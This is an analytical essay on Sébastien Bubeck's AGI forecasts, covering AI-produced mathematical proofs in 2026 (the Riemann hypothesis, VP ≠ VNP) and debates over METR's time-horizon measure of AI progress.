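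In April 2026 Bubeck said that OpenAI's models had produced more than ten completely new solutions to Erdős problems, which he considered good enough for top combinatorics journals. Some came from ChatGPT and others from internal models. Readers can check such counts against Terence Tao's public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which separates full solutions from partial ones and records when someone later finds the result in the literature. The list shows that AI had produced real solutions by then, but the total depends on how one treats human help and earlier partial results. The list cannot be used to confirm Bubeck's own judgment about journals.

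### The unit distance conjecture

Such counting mattered much less after May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points one unit apart on a line gives n − 1 such pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every positive ε. Disproving this requires finding arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed positive ε.

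Specialists had worked on the problem for decades, so nobody could dismiss the result as a forgotten paper or an untried exercise. The model produced the disproof, and nine outside experts verified it. According to *Who verifies the verifier?*, they included a Fields medalist and read about a hundred pages over a weekend. The essay raised the concern that AI could soon produce plausible proofs far faster than experts could read them, and that only formal checking in a language such as Lean would keep up. The disproof is the best candidate for when a model clearly passed Bubeck's 2023 test.

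### Proofs faster than people can read them

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once. Almost all of them came from a simple prompt to a model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, so humans did very little steering. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately.

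Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. She found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and a strange new construction at its centre. Bill Gasarch, in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, agreed that experts struggled with most of the papers. But he reported that his co-blogger Lance Fortnow had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Some of the obscurity was due to bad writing, a smaller problem than the one Bubeck had imagined in 2023.

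Another result in the release, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, shows that people can make sense of a machine's proof fairly quickly. The hypothesis is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis with many of the same consequences. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported less than two weeks after the release that number theorists were working through the proof and had found no new concepts in it. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the model had used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

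On the OpenAI podcast, Bubeck left open whether recombining known ideas, with a little reasoning added, could extend human knowledge without limit, or whether science also needs flashes of genius that only people have. The quasi-Riemann proof does not settle the question, but it shows that recombination can go much further than most number theorists had expected.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one integer in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the number of primes up to x differs from what this rule predicts by roughly √x at most. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeros of a function now called the zeta function.

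In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a related bound in the process. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it, together with a generalization. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. His attempts to get a readable text out of Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, which he chose not to release.

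Nobody has read the proof, so Lean might have checked the wrong statement, a concern Gasarch had raised about the October papers. Lean users addressed it within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly, and that several independent programs then accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, with more certainty than a referee could normally provide.

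Bubeck's 2023 scenario had come true in outline, except that the model was Claude rather than one of OpenAI's, and it didn't work alone. In the letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of them new, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, it proposed chaining together about √X theta lifts, which are transformations between functions with different symmetries, to handle a sum of length X. Quanta Magazine also stressed Alpöge's expertise and his repeated attempts with the model. The proof involved far more steering than OpenAI's October results, though the steering seems to have mattered most early on.

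The other difference is why people can't follow the proof. Bubeck had imagined concepts that no human could grasp. But the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof contained basically all the number theory of the past 50 years. This suggests that specialists know many of the ingredients and that the main obstacle is length.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a "readable edition" of 300,000. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the compact edition also passed all his checks. He is also writing a guide in ordinary mathematical prose with the help of three AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses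 that it does not prove, so people can now read parts of the argument but do not yet have a complete version written for human readers.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson in effect replied to Bubeck's question, writing that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. On this view, the proof has settled whether the hypothesis is true but has only begun to show people why. That seems right, and it means that Bubeck's 2023 test is a better measure of a model's ability to establish truths than of its ability to advance human understanding.

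Bubeck had correctly called such proofs plausible, but he did not predict when one would come. Few others did better. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the projected date for a proof was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and still 2035 just before the announcement, according to Mowshowitz.

### VP ≠ VNP

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Leslie Valiant posed the problem in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture named in Bubeck's Simons debate. It concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. On large grids, the minus signs allow shortcuts that make the determinant easy to compute. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no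 comparable shortcut.

Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), explained that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum number of additions and multiplications for an n × n grid. For large n, it is at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. A polynomial such as n^k equals 2^(k log n) if the logarithm is to base 2, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for any fixed k. No polynomial number of operations is therefore enough. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, noted. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method needs. Fortnow told readers in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to hold their breath for an AI solution to P versus NP itself.

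Claude had much less help here than with the Riemann hypothesis. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports Anthropic's statement that an internal research version of the model discovered the proof, wrote the paper and produced the Lean code, while the company's researchers helped improve the presentation. The paper is only 70 pages long, and within a day Aaronson could describe the general strategy of both companies' proofs. They compress a computation in a highly nontrivial way and then apply diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field. A model can therefore find a major proof largely by itself and still write it in a form that experts can begin to follow.

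## "AGI time" and the 2026 forecast of AI researchers

The mathematical results showed that a model could produce new knowledge, but they did not show how much of a researcher's job it could take over. On the OpenAI podcast of 28 April 2026, Bubeck discussed this using "AGI time", the length of human thinking an AI can mimic. An AI might reach AGI seconds, minutes, hours or days.

Bubeck said that in four years models had gone from mimicking seconds of human thinking to mimicking days of it. Two years earlier, they could perhaps mimic a high school student thinking about a problem for a few minutes. Now they could mimic a researcher who thinks for hours or a few days, and he described the current level as "roughly at days slash one week". The next target was weeks, if not months.

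Mathematics suits this measure because a problem can take weeks or years of thought and one false step ruins the argument. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. To think ten times as long with the same chance of success, it has to make errors about a tenth as often, or learn to find and repair them.

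### The forecast

When the host asked what would happen next, Bubeck said he was not a big fan of predicting the future. Reasoning with his head rather than his heart, he said progress had been very consistent for four years, so anybody would expect that in a year systems would think for weeks at a time, and in two years, for years at a time. He concluded that in one or two years models could do more or less everything human researchers do.

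Earlier in the conversation he had been more cautious, saying that getting to weeks or months was "open research" and that he didn't think anyone knew exactly how to do it. The forecast therefore depends on a trend continuing, with no known method for the next step. It also covers only research, which is one part of what people do, and he did not say that AGI would arrive by 2028.

If a week of thinking is 40 working hours and "years" means two working years, or 4,000 hours, Bubeck's forecast implies that AGI time would grow a hundredfold in 24 months, doubling about every 3.6 months. His account of the past implies nearly the same pace. If "seconds" in 2022 meant ten seconds, AGI time had to double about every 3.5 months to reach 40 hours by 2026. Bubeck was extending his own trend, and he gave no measurements for its earlier points.

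If AGI time grew at a steady rate, it would go from one week to ten weeks after a year and a hundred weeks after two. But if by "weeks" he meant about three weeks, it would triple in the first year and then grow 33-fold in the second. His words fit either reading, though the second reading requires growth to speed up greatly.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also measures progress in human time, but it defines its measure much more exactly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the successful times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It then runs the model on the same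 tasks and fits a curve that falls as the tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls. H is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals H.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed the milestones in *Import AI 455*. The 50% horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in 2024. It reached about 6 hours with GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Bubeck's account matches this series quite well in the early years, with models at seconds and then minutes, but for 2026 he put models at up to a week.

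A difference in success rates could account for that gap. If b were 1, a value chosen only for illustration, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 3-hour tasks 80% of the time, 12-hour tasks half the time and 40-hour tasks 23% of the time. Someone judging the model by its best work could fairly credit it with a working week, while someone who needed dependable results might say three hours. Bubeck stated no success rate and no set of tasks, so nobody can check his figure. METR states both, but its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whereas Bubeck was talking mostly about mathematics.

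METR's recent figures are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. The interval was wide because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In its January revision, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

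METR's original plot had the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, 12 hours becomes 768 hours in two years, or about 19 working weeks. Applying the same growth to the confidence interval gives a range of about 340 to 4,200 hours. Bubeck's "years" is just inside that range, so his forecast is conceivable on METR's trend but not the most likely outcome.

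### Arguments over extrapolation

Cautious extrapolations have often been too low. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. By May, according to Clark, she thought that about 100 hours by year's end was not unreasonable. That would be two and a half weeks of work on Bubeck's scale.

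The main objection is that tests differ from real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He put the leading models' 80% horizon on METR-style tasks at 26.7 hours on 1 September, using a conversion from a broader index of benchmark scores. He calculated that this was 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's own research work and 177 times the horizon for Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he used the same models for both measures, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

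Naam lists three replies to his argument: the index may be a poor guide, Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and researchers may give their agents impossible tasks. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold. If a fifth of the requests of every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, and a slightly worse one would have no 80% horizon. Success rates on tasks of a given length are easier to interpret, and OpenAI's are lower than METR's horizon would suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They also failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model.

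METR does not claim that an eight-hour horizon means an AI can do a professional's daily work. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human testers lack the background knowledge of people in the job. It has also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. Naam's evidence therefore counts less against METR than against people who read its chart as a forecast about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticizes that reading.

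Another dispute is whether equal multiples of time are equally big improvements. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the jump from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 less impressive. But the later rise to 6 and 12 hours was on the harder part of the scale, so the finding doesn't suggest that progress has slowed.

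Lewis (2026) argued more broadly in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Without such a scale, he wrote, nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially. Bubeck's units illustrate this problem because the steps between them are uneven, even though the progression from seconds to minutes to hours to days sounds regular. A minute is 60 seconds and an hour is 60 minutes, but a working day is 8 hours, a working week is 5 days, and a working year is about 50 weeks. The last steps were therefore the smallest, and the step Bubeck expects next is almost as large as the first.

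METR's growth rate is more robust than its individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the growth rate to account for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This supports Bubeck's claim that past progress was consistent, at least on METR's kind of task, but it gives no reason to expect the same growth to continue for two more years.

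Proponents of fast timelines can also point to AI's effect on AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR studied Anthropic's research and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as a strong reason to expect fully automated AI research sooner, though he thought a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Naam complained that Anthropic had made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

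Both sets of findings can be true, because an agent that reliably handles many short tasks can speed up a laboratory a great deal while failing most long ones. But Bubeck's forecast is about models doing nearly all of a researcher's work, and a faster laboratory is only indirect evidence for that.

### What a long stretch of thinking leaves out

AGI time measures depth, whereas the Sparks paper had relied on breadth. A program could usefully analyse chess positions for a year without being general. Bubeck answered that OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics, so he fully expected similar progress in all the sciences. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, which offers some support. But the horizons in those fields started from different levels, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, a variation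 that a single figure such as "one week" does not show.

The variation seems to depend partly on how easily a computer can check the answer. Developers can use reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding, where a program can mark attempts right or wrong, but it is harder to apply to a choice of research direction that may take years to show results. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, said he was not surprised. Clark also acknowledged that mathematics and computer science might be unusually open to AI invention, although he saw a more than 60% chance that AI research would need no humans by the end of 2028.

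It also matters whether one counts the person's time or the AI's. METR warns that its horizon does not measure how long an AI can work on its own, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Even Clark described the rising horizon as an increase in how long systems can work independently. Bubeck spoke sometimes of mimicking a researcher who thinks for days and sometimes of "systems that can think for weeks". The second phrase could simply mean systems that run for weeks, and by that measure a slow model would do well.

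A large amount of work also does not always require a long period of connected thought. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Long tasks in its sense are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault. The distinction matters for the automated researcher, which Bubeck described as a model or a collection of models working alone for a long period, because a hundred agents working for a day have not necessarily done anything that takes a hundred days of connected thought.

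Another limitation is memory, which Bubeck had named as a gap in 2023. Ernest Ryu said on the podcast that a chat session can hold roughly 50 pages of a mathematics paper. Many papers are longer, and the thinking behind even a short one can fill far more pages than the paper itself. He expected models to deal with this as mathematicians do, by condensing each day's ideas into notes and returning to them later. OpenAI's coding tool Codex already did something similar by compressing its conversations as it worked.

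Models have since become much better at staying on track. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI's September model stayed coherent over billions of tokens (pieces of text) in a single agent's session. That is far more than 50 pages and removes much of the practical obstacle Ryu described. The model still lacks the lasting ability to learn new concepts that Bubeck wanted in 2023, because a model that reads its own notes may not have learned anything it will retain elsewhere.

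### OpenAI's targets and the "AGI era"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, declared this goal met and gave March 2028 as the target for a full automated researcher. That is a month before Bubeck's two years are up, so his forecast is close to his employer's plan, and the two shouldn't count as independent estimates.

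In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organization. This figure measures running time, including failed work, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of research output. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, although this may partly reflect what researchers chose to delegate. The 46% figure comes from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November and subtitled "The jagged frontier".

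Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a bolder claim when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Asked whether it could herald AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model," according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). His answer was more tentative than the article's headline, which announced an "AGI era", or Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), which went further and reported that OpenAI said the model had crossed the AGI threshold.

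OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Its *GPT-6 Astra* launch page gives impressive evidence of breadth, including demonstrations of Astra designing a circuit board and filling in a tax form. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the puzzles that Bubeck and Bender had discussed, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use. These results make Brockman's "might" defensible, but they don't show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. In OpenAI's account of its own laboratory three days later, people still made the main decisions, which suggests that it doesn't.

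Bubeck does not appear to have publicly endorsed Brockman's view between May and December 2026, or to have given a date for AGI. His April forecast is still the closest he has come to giving one, and neither of its deadlines has passed. He may have been too cautious about mathematics, where one model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. In OpenAI's own research, agents were failing at about half of the tasks that take people an afternoon.

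### Why Bubeck wants more scientists

On the podcast, the host said that some people in the sciences thought scientists would no longer be needed. "This is terrible," Bubeck said, and asked listeners not to say it. He thinks the world needs more scientists than ever, and that they need to be very good at their craft. People do science to understand things and gain more control over their surroundings, such as by curing diseases. An AI doesn't suffer from those diseases or care about curing them, so humans must stay in control and guide it towards the problems that matter.

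This is hard to reconcile with his forecast. If models can soon do more or less everything researchers do, society may need people to choose goals, but it is not obvious why it would need more researchers, since patients and voters can also decide which diseases matter. Bubeck even said that models were already asking questions good enough for people to consider writing papers about. METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful suggests that this skill is less general than he implied, which supports his case for scientists but weakens his forecast.

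His better argument was that expertise is still needed. He said that he and Ryu could get new results from ChatGPT because of their years of training. He worried that people would stop doing the patient work needed to understand a result deeply and would ask ChatGPT for a simpler explanation instead. But his experience with Ryu shows only that experts were needed to work with the models of April 2026. OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a simple prompt, suggest that experts are becoming less necessary for finding proofs, even if they are still needed to understand them.

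The two views are consistent if Bubeck means that models will be able to do a researcher's tasks while people still decide what to study and make sense of the answers. On that reading, "more or less everything" excludes the part of science he considers most important, and human scientists would still have a great deal to do even if a system met his forecast in full.
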